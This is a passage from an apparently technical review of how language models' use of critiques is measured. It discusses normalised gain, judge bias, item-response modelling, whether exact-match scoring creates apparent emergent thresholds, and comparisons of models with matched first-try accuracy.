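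Errors by the judge affect the measures differently. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict 10 percent of the time. A model whose true score rises from 80 to 100 percent will appear to go from 74 to 90. Its normalised gain falls from 100 percent to 62, although it corrected every error. The judge's mistakes keep the highest measurable score below 100, and the closer a model gets to that limit, the more normalised gain understates its improvement. This would work against the large model, so its lead on real conversations could be larger than it looks. But if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's, the bias could go either way.

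The choice of outcome matters as much as the formula. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had the judge choose the better of two revisions, one written with a comment and one without. On planted errors, it preferred the version with the comment for the small model, by 51 to 34 percent, and the version without it for the large model, by 38 to 27 percent (the rest were ties). Yet the large model fixed more errors with comments, so measuring only these preferences would wrongly suggest that comments harm large models. In the 205 cases where the large model fixed the error only with the comment, the judge picked the fixed version 54.6 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent in the small model's equivalent cases. The researchers' explanation is that an error the large model can't find alone is also hard for a judge of similar ability to notice, so style sways the judge's choice.

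### Does the gain fall because the headroom shrinks?

Hou and colleagues used normalised gain to test why their hints helped strong models less. Unlike critiques, hints come before the first answer, but normalised gain is calculated the same way. Across 17 pairings of a model and a question set, the raw gain fell as first-try accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.60. Each extra 10 points of first-try accuracy went with about 1.9 points less gain. The four pairings that started at 85 percent or higher gained 1.0 point on average, and the other thirteen gained 6.2. After dividing the gain by the headroom, the correlation with first-try accuracy was only −0.19 and not statistically significant (p = 0.46). Hou and colleagues cite this as support for their conclusion that hints help strong models less because those models have fewer errors left to correct.

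The correlation is not significant, but seventeen pairings are too few to show whether normalised gain falls or stays level as starting scores rise. A correlation of −0.19 from 17 independent pairings would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.6 to +0.3, which includes the strong decline that Hou and colleagues found in the raw gains. These pairings share models and questions, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

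On a single set of questions, A-OKVQA, normalised gain falls steeply from the smaller to the larger model in each family.

| Family | Smaller model: first try | Normalised gain | Larger model: first try | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5, Haiku and Opus | 78.3% | 28% | 91.0% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5, Flash Lite and Flash | 82.9% | 45% | 91.9% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5.2 | 84.4% | 24% | 90.2% | 9% |

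The pooled correlation hides this because of VCR, a set of questions about film stills. The three smaller models started lowest on VCR, at 62 to 63 percent, and had normalised gains of only 9 to 15 percent. The hints corrected only 23 to 34 percent of these models' errors on VCR, compared with 46 to 62 percent on A-OKVQA. These low gains from low starting scores offset the decline from smaller to larger models on A-OKVQA. Part of that decline may come from training the hint writer on the smaller models' mistakes.

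### Designs that avoid the problem

It may be better to change the experiment than to look for a better formula. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, for example, gave every model the same wrong draft. This shows which model does better with the same mistake and the same comment. The comparison must still adjust for the retry baseline, because a strong model notices more planted errors by itself than a weaker one (86 percent against 43), so the models again start from different points. Planted errors are also single changes to otherwise good answers, whereas a model's own errors often follow from a misunderstanding that it would have to give up.

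A second option is to compare models with the same first-try accuracy, which shows whether equally capable models differ in how much they gain from a critique. The choice of formula then doesn't affect which model gains more, because the one that finishes higher has the larger raw, normalised and log-odds gains. Don-Yehiya and colleagues provide a rough example. Without comments, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B resolved 48.5 percent of about 400 planted errors, nearly the same as the 49.2 percent in the table for Qwen3-8B. With comments, GPT-OSS-20B reached only 54.7 percent, while Qwen3-8B reached 80.8 percent. GPT-OSS-20B gained about a fifth as much, despite having more than twice as many parameters. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call the GPT-OSS-20B results initial, and a problem with the set-up could explain the small gain. If it is real, feedback use depends on something other than size or base capability.

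Matching models by their first-try accuracy has limits as well. A small model that equals a larger one on the first try is usually newer or better trained, so the two still differ in more than size. Two models with equal accuracy can also have different chances of solving individual problems. For example, suppose two models each solve half of a test, and a critique adds 1.5 to the log-odds of success on every problem for both. The first model has a 50 percent chance on each problem, and the critique raises its accuracy to 82 percent. The second has a 12 percent chance on half the problems and an 88 percent chance on the rest. The critique raises those chances to 38 and 97 percent, for an average of 67 percent. The first model gains almost twice as much accuracy, although the critique has the same effect on the log-odds for both.

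A third option keeps the formula but replaces the starting score with the retry baseline:

(accuracy with critique − accuracy with retry) / (1 − accuracy with retry).

Normalised gain calculated from the retry score measures the share of problems a retry would have left wrong that the critique solves. In the earlier example, where a model scores 40 percent at first, 50 after a retry and 55 after a critique, the ordinary normalised gain is 25 percent and the gain from the retry score is 10 percent. The normalised gains calculated above from the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues are of this second kind, because they start from the revision without a comment.

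Even this version assumes that a critique never stops a model from solving a problem that it would have solved on a retry. On the planted errors, the large model's net gain was about 186 drafts out of 2,000, but it fixed 205 only with the comment, so it must have fixed about 19 only without it. Of the 274 drafts that it failed to fix alone, it fixed 75 percent with the comment. The normalised gain is only 68 percent, because it subtracts the 19 lost drafts from the 205 before dividing by 274. Some of those 19 losses are probably due to chance, since a model that revises the same draft twice won't always get the same result.

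### Modelling each problem separately

The most complete approach drops the averages and estimates a separate difficulty for each problem. This is what item-response models do, which testing organisations use to compare people who have taken different questions. The psychologist Susan Embretson proposed a version for measuring change between tests in 1991, with one term for a person's initial ability and further terms for later changes. A version for critiques could be:

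log-odds that model *i* solves problem *j* = θᵢ − bⱼ + ρᵢR + δᵢC

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and bⱼ is the problem's difficulty. *R* is 1 on a second attempt and 0 on the first, so ρᵢ is the effect of trying again. *C* is 1 if the model has seen a critique and 0 if not, so δᵢ is the effect of the critique beyond that of another attempt. A model whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it on the first attempt. If ρᵢ is 0.5 and δᵢ is 1, the chance rises to 62 percent on a second attempt without a critique and 82 percent with one.

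δᵢ measures how much a critique raises a given model's odds of solving a problem of a given difficulty. Plotting δᵢ against the number of parameters directly tests whether feedback use is a separate skill that appears at some size. If it is, δᵢ would be near zero for models below that size and higher for models above it, even if general ability, θᵢ, grew steadily throughout. If larger models are only better at the task, θᵢ would grow and δᵢ would show no jump.

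The model also corrects for the spread of difficulties that made the matched comparison above misleading, because it works on each problem's odds before averaging. In that example, it would give both language models a δ of 1.5, although the log-odds of their average scores rose by 1.5 for the first and only 0.73 for the second. The log-odds gains in the table of large and small models also come from averages, so they understate the effect on any single problem, and by more for whichever model's chances of success vary more between problems.

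This method requires more data and more assumptions. Estimating bⱼ takes many models or several attempts at each problem. The equation assumes that a critique helps a model equally on every problem, so it needs another term if critiques identify the error on some problems and mislead on others. It also treats the second attempt as a fresh try, although models often copy their first answer. If only failed problems receive a critique, the second attempts come from a selected group, and the fit has to include the failed first attempts. Otherwise, lucky successes on the second try will appear as an effect of feedback.

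## Can the scoring rule create the threshold?

Repair rates, normalised gains and log-odds are all calculated from a count of right answers, so a marking rule that distorts the count distorts them too. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that in many reports of sudden abilities, the models had improved steadily and an all-or-nothing score made the improvement look like a jump. They tested this idea on GPT-3 models of the same four sizes that Scheurer and colleagues used in the word-removal test.

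### How steady progress becomes a jump

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one, so a loss of zero means that the model was certain and correct. Average loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow, and Schaeffer and colleagues write this as a power law,

loss per token = (N/c)^α,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *c* and α are constants, with α negative. The chance of getting one token right is then p = e^(−loss), which climbs smoothly towards 1. If an answer has *L* tokens, and the errors on different tokens are independent, then

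exact-match accuracy = p^L.

The apparent threshold comes from raising per-token accuracy to the power of the answer's length. In the table, each model makes half as many errors per token as the one before it. The other columns show the percentage of answers that match exactly, for three answer lengths.

| Error rate per token | 1 token | 5 tokens | 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 | 8 | 0.004 |
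| 20% | 80 | 33 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 90 | 59 | 12 |
| 5% | 95 | 77 | 36 |
| 2.5% | 97.5 | 88 | 60 |

Scores on one-token answers rise by less with each increase in model size. On twenty-token answers, the two smallest models score almost nothing and scores then rise to 60 percent across the next three, although the models' ability does not jump at any size.

A small test makes the flat part of the curve look flatter. A model with a true score of 1.2 percent will get nothing right on 50 problems more often than not, and the weakest model in the table would need about 27,000 problems for one expected success. The shortage of large models also makes the rise look more sudden. If a series has only one model in the range where the score climbs, the line on the graph goes from the floor to a high value in one step.

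The word-removal test had long targets and included only one model above 6.7 billion parameters. However, its 1,350 trials per model were enough to measure low accuracy. Ada, the smallest model, scored 1.0 percent, which is 13 or 14 correct sentences, so even its score was above zero.

Multiple-choice tests distort results differently because a model gets credit only if it gives the right option the highest probability. A model can raise its probability on the right option from 10 to 30 percent and still score zero on the question, then score one after a small further increase.

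### What Schaeffer and colleagues tested

If the scoring rule creates the threshold, re-scoring the same outputs with partial credit should turn the jump into a smooth rise. Small models should also score above chance, even on exact match, when the test is large enough to detect it. As answers get longer, exact match should fall geometrically, while a partial-credit score should fall only in rough proportion to length.

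Schaeffer and colleagues had the GPT-3 models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. On exact match, accuracy jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the output into the target, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test problems, every model scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

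They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 test tasks on which other researchers had reported emergent abilities. In an existing hand-made list of these abilities, more than 92 percent appeared under two of the 39 metrics, exact match and multiple-choice marking. That figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two metrics, because if most tasks use them, most emergent abilities will appear under them anyway. A second check avoids this problem. Google's LaMDA models showed jumps on some tasks under multiple-choice marking, and these jumps disappeared when the researchers re-scored the tasks with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and the truth.

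Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. A network that reads handwritten digits improves gradually as it grows. When they gave credit only for reading several digits in a row correctly, the same kind of network seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

This is good evidence that a metric can create an apparent threshold, and that it did so in these arithmetic tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities are products of the metric, not that language models have none. The argument therefore has to be checked case by case, and they did not check critiques.

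### Re-scoring the word-removal table

The word-removal scores have the shape expected under this explanation. One can check the fit by inverting the formula. If every target had *L* tokens, an exact-match score of *A* would imply a per-token accuracy of A^(1/L).

Scheurer and colleagues give no token counts, but their appendix allows an estimate. The shortest target is "such a nice person" with a full stop, which is about five tokens. Each insult left in adds three or four tokens, counting the insult, an article and an "and". Across the 27 combinations in the test, the targets run from about 5 tokens to nearly 40 and average just under 20.

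Twenty tokens is therefore a fair average, but some targets are shorter, and a weak model is most likely to get those right. The table shows per-token accuracy, first assuming that every target has 20 tokens and then that a target has 5 tokens plus 3.5 for each remaining insult. All figures except those in the last column are percentages.

| Models and score | Ada | Babbage | Curie | Davinci | Emergence score |
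|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, exact match | 1.0 | 1.1 | 8.7 | 38.5 | 4.9 |
| GPT-3, per token, 20 tokens | 79 | 80 | 89 | 95 | 2.3 |
| GPT-3, per token, mixed lengths | 60 | 61 | 83 | 94 | 2.9 |
| InstructGPT, exact match | 1.6 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 35.6 | 11.7 |
| InstructGPT, per token, 20 tokens | 81 | 83 | 86 | 95 | 4.2 |
| InstructGPT, per token, mixed lengths | 65 | 69 | 78 | 94 | 3.5 |

The last column gives BIG-Bench's measure of emergence, which Schaeffer and colleagues also used. It is the difference between the best and worst scores, divided by the typical step from one model to the next (the square root of the median squared step). It equals 3 for four models that improve in equal steps.

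Per-token accuracy does not jump only at the largest model. In plain GPT-3, the biggest step is from Babbage to Curie. Under the mixed-length assumption, the instruction-tuned models gain 9, 12 and 11 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, so their accuracy rises in nearly a straight line against the logarithm of size. When scored by exact match, the same models have an emergence score of 11.7.

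This shows that a smooth account is possible, but not that it is true, because any four rising scores can be turned into four rising per-token accuracies. A stricter test is whether the scores fit a single power law, under which every tenfold increase in size should cut the loss per token by the same percentage. The scores partly fail this test. For the instruction-tuned models, the cuts are 18 percent from Ada to Babbage, 28 percent from Babbage to Curie and 52 percent from Curie to Davinci. If all targets have the same length, these percentages do not depend on the guess of 20 tokens, because the length cancels out. Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration, and a curve can be smooth without following one. Still, the tuned models improved faster at the top of the range than the power law predicts.

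The assumption that errors are independent is also false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Errors tend to cluster, because a model that loses its place in a sentence gets several tokens wrong in a row. Suppose a model copies one sentence in a hundred perfectly and gets half the tokens right in the other 99. Its exact-match score is 1 percent and its true per-token accuracy is about 50 percent, but the formula for 20 tokens estimates it at 79 percent. The small models may therefore have been much further behind Davinci than the table suggests.

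Some failures are not errors on single tokens, and their possible causes could make a capable model look incapable. One is the comma missing from the printed target, described earlier. Another is that the models wrote until they produced a line break or reached 200 tokens. A model that gave the right sentence and then continued with another would apparently have failed, since the appendix describes trimming the output for the summaries but not for this test.

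Sorting the results by target length would help separate the explanations. If independent copying errors are the cause, Davinci should match about 75 percent of the shortest targets and 13 percent of the longest. Ada should match about 8 percent of the shortest and almost none of the others. If a model fails because it doesn't understand the message, its score should depend more on how many words it has to remove than on how many it has to copy. The published tables average over all these cases.

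### Following the message or copying the sentence

A model passes a trial only if it removes the right words and reproduces the rest, so

exact match = (share of trials with the right words removed) × (share of those with the rest intact).

Davinci's score of 38.5 percent could mean that it always removed the right words and copied the rest correctly 38.5 percent of the time. It could equally mean that it removed the right words in half the trials and copied the rest correctly in 77 percent of those. Ada's score of 1 percent is also ambiguous, because there was no copy-only test. Ada would have followed the message about half the time if it could copy only 2 percent of sentences of the same length, but almost never if it could copy 80 percent of them.

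Edit distance works well for arithmetic, but it doesn't solve this. For example, if a message asks a model to remove one of ten insults from a sentence, the target has about 31 words. A model that ignores the message and copies the original is only three words away from the target, so it would score about 90 percent. If edit distance improved smoothly from Ada to Davinci, the models might only be getting better at copying.

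A graded score of feedback use has to measure the changes the critique asked for separately from everything else. For the word-removal test, that takes two figures: the share of the named insults that the model removed and the share of the other words that it kept. A model that copies the original scores 0 percent on the first and 100 percent on the second, and one that returns nothing scores the reverse. Reporting both figures for all four model sizes would show whether the small models failed to follow the critique, failed to keep the other words, or both.

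### Counting the points that a revision takes up

Scheurer and colleagues did use a graded score for the summaries in the same study. A researcher read each revision and judged whether it addressed at least one point in the comment, more than one, or all of them. In one example, the first summary is about whether a woman should find out if her "committed" boyfriend lied about visiting an old flame. The comment says to drop "committed", say that the visit was early in the relationship, mention that the boyfriend has already denied it, and add that he has lied before. The chosen revision makes all four changes.

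The revision written without the comment keeps "committed" and makes none of these changes, but it adds that the woman is torn about raising the matter, another change requested in the comment. A model can make a requested change by chance, so this score needs a retry baseline, as accuracy does.

Counting points gives partial credit for following the critique and no credit for copying. It requires a judge, and it treats trivial and important points alike. The main limitation here is that the researchers used it only on the largest model. Counting points on Curie's revisions would have directly tested whether the scoring rule created the threshold.

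### Cells, grids and three kinds of change

Logic puzzles can be scored in finer steps without a judge. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which a model must work out facts such as the name, drink and hobby of the person in each house. The answer is a grid with one cell per fact. Under the usual score, a puzzle is right only if every cell is right. Cell accuracy is the average share of cells that are right.

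After each attempt, a program compared the grid with the solution and gave the model the correct contents of up to four wrong cells, for example that the person in House 1 is Eric, not Alice. Choi and colleagues then used three measures to compare each answer with the next.

| Measure | Which cells it counts | What share it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-preserving ratio | Right before the revision | Still right afterwards |
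| Feedback acceptance ratio | Flagged by the feedback | Right afterwards |
| Correction through reasoning ratio | Wrong before but not flagged | Right afterwards |

Suppose a grid has 24 cells and 16 are right. The feedback flags four of the eight wrong cells. The model fixes three of those and one of the four unflagged ones, but gets one wrong that was right before. The preserving ratio is 15 out of 16 (94 percent), acceptance is 3 out of 4 (75 percent) and correction through reasoning is 1 out of 4 (25 percent). Cell accuracy rises from 67 to 79 percent. The whole-grid score stays at zero, so by that score the model made no use of the feedback.

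The acceptance ratio is the closest of the three to feedback use in the narrow sense, because the message gives the right value and the model only has to fill it in. Correction through reasoning depends much more on general ability, because the model has to work out what else follows from a corrected cell. It also includes cells that the model would have fixed on a retry. The preserving ratio is one minus the harm rate, counted over cells instead of problems.

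Choi and colleagues report these measures for three small models, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, over ten turns. The preserving ratio stayed above 90 percent. Acceptance fell in later turns, and correction through reasoning eventually dropped below 10 percent. Selection probably explains some of this decline, because feedback can only flag cells that are still wrong, so the later turns contain the cells and puzzles the model has already failed to fix.

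The measures can also move in opposite directions, which a single score would hide. When the researchers removed the earlier conversation and kept only the problem, the last answer and the last message, the models became worse at preserving correct cells, but Gemma and Llama became better at correcting cells that the feedback did not flag.

A model can preserve most right cells and still get a low whole-grid score. If each right cell has a 95 percent chance of surviving a revision, 20 right cells all survive only 36 percent of the time (again assuming independence). The results show that models of 4 to 8 billion parameters act on precise corrections. But the three models are close in size and come from different families, so comparing them can't show how acceptance changes with size.

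### A tipping point that partial credit does not remove

Some thresholds remain after re-scoring, which is the most direct reply to the metric argument. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 tasks and plotted each model's scores against its training loss instead of its size. Models of different sizes with the same loss had about the same scores.

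On eight tasks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Two of these four are multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. The other two are GSM8K and its Chinese translation.

Du and colleagues re-scored the two examinations with continuous measures, the probability that the model gave to the right option and the Brier score, and the tipping point stayed where it was. They also explain that a Brier score can improve smoothly without the model learning anything about the questions. On a question with four options, a model that is always certain of option A has an average Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better), and one that gives each option 25 percent has 0.75. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less certain, and only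 a score below 0.75 is better than guessing.

Du and colleagues suspect that the published LaMDA scores were divided by the number of options, which would put the guessing level at 0.25 for two options, 0.1875 for four and 0.16 for five. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks in the published graph, and the smooth curves hide a real threshold. They inferred the division from the size of the numbers, so it is not certain. Either way, a graded score needs to be compared with a guessing baseline before its early improvement can be called progress.

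The finding is narrower than it first appears. After the tipping point, scores climbed gradually, so the curve has a bend in it and not a leap. The continuous measures covered only multiple-choice questions, whereas the word-removal test asked for a whole sentence. And the threshold is in loss, not size. If loss falls with size as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size removes and α is now positive, then a tipping point at loss η corresponds to a size of N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α). This size applies only to a given amount of training text. A smaller model can reach the same loss by training on more.

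A tipping point of this kind in critique use would favour the capability reading. The ability would appear once a model had learned enough in general, so a small, well-trained model could have it while a larger, poorly trained one did not.

### Thresholds that depend on the training run

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) disagree with both sides in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained the same small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. In one task, the models practised adding numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers.

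At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size, but the share of successful runs rose gradually. Training one model at each size, as is usual, would therefore show a sudden jump for some seeds and a steady rise for others.

To check whether exact match had created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues re-scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which changes continuously. The groups remained. Their second experiment is less open to the objection that a worst-token score is nearly as strict as exact match. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of two Qwen2.5 models and retrained each model 80 times on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 10 percent MMLU questions, the 0.5-billion-parameter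 model split into a group near 0 percent accuracy and another at 25 percent, the guessing level, or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model always scored around that level or above it. The smaller model's loss also fell into two groups, and a statistical test gave a probability below 0.001 that this was chance.

The runs that scored near 0 percent had not learned to answer with the letter of an option, so the "ability" being measured was mainly following the format. This may also matter for critiques, because a model that doesn't recognise the layout of a revision prompt will fail whatever the critique contains.

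The word-removal table has one training run for each size of GPT-3. If the ability to follow a critique varies between runs as addition did, Curie's low score and Davinci's high one could be due to chance. The InstructGPT versions don't help settle this, because they were probably trained from the same four runs or close relatives of them. Nobody is likely to train dozens of 175-billion-parameter models to find out. The synthetic experiments also suggest that the size at which any run can succeed may be far below the size at which most runs do, so "only the largest model can" may be a poor summary even where the jump is real.

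### When all-or-nothing is the right rule

Partial credit can make a model look more useful than it is. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, and a sentence with one of its three insults left in is still not fit to publish. Someone who needs finished work cares about exact match, so the difference that matters to them is between Ada's 1 percent and Davinci's 38.5 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric arguably depends on what people want, and they knew of no study of whether people judge in this all-or-nothing way.

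The model size above which revision is useful will rise with the length of the answer. To get half its answers exactly right, a model needs a per-token accuracy of 87 percent if answers have 5 tokens, 96.6 percent if they have 20 and 99.3 percent if they have 100. The claim that small models can't use feedback would then hold for long documents but not for short ones, even if the models understood the messages equally well in both cases.

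This suggests that a remedy for a small model is to make it rewrite less. In the main method that Choi and colleagues propose, the user edits the model's answer instead of sending a message. The user corrects the faulty passage and deletes what depended on it, and the model continues from there. In the experiments, GPT-5 mini made the corrections in place of a person. Qwen2.5 7B solved 86 percent of 500 hard mathematics problems after nine rounds of ordinary feedback and 93 percent with this method.

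In a third condition, the model received the corrected passage in a message and had to respond to it in the full conversation. It again solved 86 percent, so on these problems correcting the text helped only when the model could continue directly from it. On graduate-level science questions, the model solved 46 percent with ordinary feedback, 69 percent with direct continuation and 61 percent with the corrected passage in a message, so most of the improvement there came from the correction itself. The method removes the need to copy, but it also removes the earlier conversation, and the editor interprets the critique for the model. A gain from it therefore does not show that the small model uses feedback well.

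### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

The argument about metrics is unresolved. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that continuous metrics smooth some jumps while others persist. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book-length survey, says the suddenness of these abilities "has been contested" and sets out the explanation by Schaeffer and colleagues. Since Wei and colleagues defined emergence in 2022, it has become hard to defend a threshold that rests on exact match alone, but it is equally hard to dismiss every threshold as an artefact of the metric, because some bends and clusters remain under a continuous one.

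All of this evidence comes from tasks without critiques. None of the feedback studies described so far re-scored revisions from a series of model sizes with a continuous measure, so they haven't tested whether the metric explains the feedback threshold. The closest is the summary experiment by Saunders and colleagues, where revision made little difference in the smaller models even though people judged the results by preference instead of exact match. This is some evidence that exact match doesn't fully explain the pattern, although a preference between two summaries also hides small improvements.

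The missing experiment would be easy to run on openly available models. It would use a model family with many sizes between 1 and 100 billion parameters, so that the evidence for a rise doesn't depend on a single model. Each model would receive the same flawed sentences and feedback messages, and in a second condition would only copy the finished target. Researchers could then report exact match, the share of requested changes made and the share of the remaining text preserved, separately for short and long sentences. If the share of requested changes rose smoothly with size while exact match jumped, the scoring rule would have created the threshold. If that share instead stayed at the level of an unguided retry up to some size and then rose, the threshold would be real, and the copy-only condition would show whether it came from using feedback or from writing out a long sentence correctly.

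## Do models with the same first-try accuracy gain differently from feedback?

If the ability to use feedback were just part of base capability, a model's first-try accuracy would determine how much it gains from critiques. On a graph of gain against first-try accuracy, all models would lie on one curve, apart from sampling noise. If models with the same first-try accuracy gain very different amounts, something else affects the gain. It could be a separate skill in using feedback, but some models may simply do better on a retry even without feedback, and first-try accuracy may be a poor measure of base capability.

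Cupiał and colleagues drew this graph for their thirteen students on each of their four tasks, with normalised gain after ten attempts on the vertical axis. Students with similar first-try accuracy had very different normalised gains, and the researchers conclude that first-try accuracy and gain from feedback are different capabilities. Rankings of models also suggest this. In *When Benchmarks Talk*, Pan, Shar and colleagues compared ten programming models on ordinary tests and on a version where the task description is obscured and a simulated user gives feedback. The order of the models often changed greatly between the two, though part of that change may come from how well each model handles a vague request.

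### Five models that start level

Cupiał and colleagues report per-student results on Omni-MATH, the set of Olympiad problems. Five students had similar first-try accuracy in the retry run, between 9 and 12 percent. The table gives percentages of problems solved.

| Student | First try | Ten attempts, no critique | Ten attempts, best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 11.6 | 22.9 | 46.7 |
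| Llama 3.1, 8B | 9.4 | 24.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 11.1 | 40.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 9.8 | 34.4 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 12.1 | 61.7 | 72.5 |

With their best teachers, these students' final scores differed by up to 26 points, far more than chance could produce. So first-try accuracy does not determine how much a model gains from feedback.

The third column shows that the students were already up to 39 points apart without any critique. With Gemma 4 26B as the teacher for both, Qwen3.5 4B finished 19 points ahead of Llama 3B, but it was already 17 points ahead after retrying alone. The critiques added about 24 points for one and 25 for the other. Qwen3.5 9B, however, gained more from them, about 34 points.

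### A stronger starter that finishes behind

Cupiał and colleagues illustrate their claim with two of the strongest students. GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks, but Gemma usually finished ahead. Averaged over all teachers, GPT-OSS-120B went from 68 to 81 percent on the Codeforces programming problems, while Gemma went from 58 to 91. On the Linguini puzzles about unfamiliar languages, GPT-OSS-120B went from 14 to 25 percent and Gemma from 10 to 37.

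ARC-AGI1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, is the exception. Gemma's first-try accuracy is about 53 percent there and GPT-OSS-120B's is 28 percent. GPT-OSS-120B has a slightly larger raw gain, but it also has much more room to improve, so Gemma's normalised gain is probably higher there too.

The retry run changes how this pair looks. The table below gives gains in percentage points after ten attempts.

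| Task | GPT-OSS-120B, retry | Gemma 4 31B, retry | GPT-OSS-120B, best teacher | Gemma 4 31B, best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 14.3 | 23.6 | 15.0 | 31.1 |
| Codeforces | 9.4 | 27.1 | 17.8 | 35.2 |
| Linguini | 12.3 | 19.3 | 20.0 | 33.3 |

On Codeforces, Gemma gains 17.7 points more than GPT-OSS-120B from retrying alone and 17.4 points more with the best teacher, so the critiques did not widen the gap. Gemma had already overtaken GPT-OSS-120B without them, by 84 percent to 78. On the other two tasks, retrying accounts for a little over half of Gemma's advantage in gain, and the rest is consistent with better use of critiques. This pair of models is therefore weaker evidence that using feedback is a separate skill than the before-and-after scores suggest.

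### When first-try accuracy is a poor measure of ability

Some first-try scores are unexpectedly low. Gemma 4 26B solved 23 percent of the Omni-MATH problems on the first try, about half as many as Gemma 4 E4B, a much smaller model of the same family. Qwen3.5 27B solved 12 percent on the first try and 62 percent after ten unaided attempts, so its first-try score understates its base capability.

One possible cause is the limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt, since a model that reasons at length may reach it before answering. If a low first score reflects unfinished answers, the model will seem to gain a lot from feedback when it only needed another attempt.

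Matching models by their accuracy after ten unaided attempts gives a fairer test. Gemma 4 26B was the teacher for every score with a teacher in this table, including its own on Codeforces.

| Task | Student | First try | Ten attempts, no critique | Ten attempts, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | Gemma 4 26B | 31.7 | 75.8 | 86.7 |
| Codeforces | GPT-OSS-120B | 68.1 | 77.5 | 86.5 |
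| Omni-MATH | Qwen3.5 2B | 5.9 | 22.3 | 41.6 |
| Omni-MATH | Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 24.6 | 51.8 |
| ARC-AGI1 | GPT-OSS-20B | 11.5 | 33.8 | 42.5 |
| ARC-AGI1 | Qwen3.5 27B | 9.6 | 36.8 | 76.0 |

On Codeforces, two students that started 36 points apart were nearly level after retrying and finished level with the teacher, as the capability reading predicts. On Omni-MATH, a 2-point difference after retrying became a 10-point difference with critiques. That increase is suggestive but only about two standard errors.

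The ARC-AGI1 pair is the study's best evidence that using feedback is a separate ability. The two students had the same first-try accuracy and nearly the same accuracy after retrying, but Qwen3.5 27B gained 39 points from the same teacher's comments and GPT-OSS-20B gained 9. With 400 puzzles, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less clear what this ability consists of. On these puzzles, a teacher's comment can state the whole rule, as in the earlier example of the cross. Unaided attempts mostly test whether a model can work out a rule from examples, which is a different task from applying a rule that someone has stated. Qwen3.5 27B may be better at carrying out a precise instruction. That counts as feedback use in the broad sense, but in the narrow sense it may be ordinary competence.

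### Subtracting the retry gain for all thirteen

The comparison can include every student by checking whether the gain with the best teacher minus the gain from retrying tends to be larger for students with higher first-try accuracy. Spearman's rank correlation measures this by ranking the students on both quantities and comparing the ranks. It is +1 if the two orders agree exactly and −1 if they are opposite. For Llama 1B on Omni-MATH, the difference is 24.0 − 7.4 = 16.6 points. Ranks, from lowest to highest, are in brackets.

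| Student | First try | Best-teacher gain minus retry gain | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.7 (1) | 16.6 (7) | 36 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 5.9 (2) | 18.6 (9) | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 (3) | 25.6 (12) | 81 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9.8 (4) | 33.8 (13) | 81 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 11.1 (5) | 25.4 (11) | 36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.6 (6) | 24.1 (10) | 16 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 12.1 (7) | 9.4 (4) | 9 |
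| Gemma 4 26B | 23.4 (8) | 17.4 (8) | 0 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 26.1 (9) | 15.0 (6) | 9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.4 (10) | 7.5 (3) | 49 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 45.1 (11) | 10.6 (5) | 36 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.5 (12) | 5.8 (2) | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 53.5 (13) | 0.7 (1) | 144 |

The squared differences add up to 646. With *n* students,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × 646 / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 3,876 / 2,184 = −0.77.

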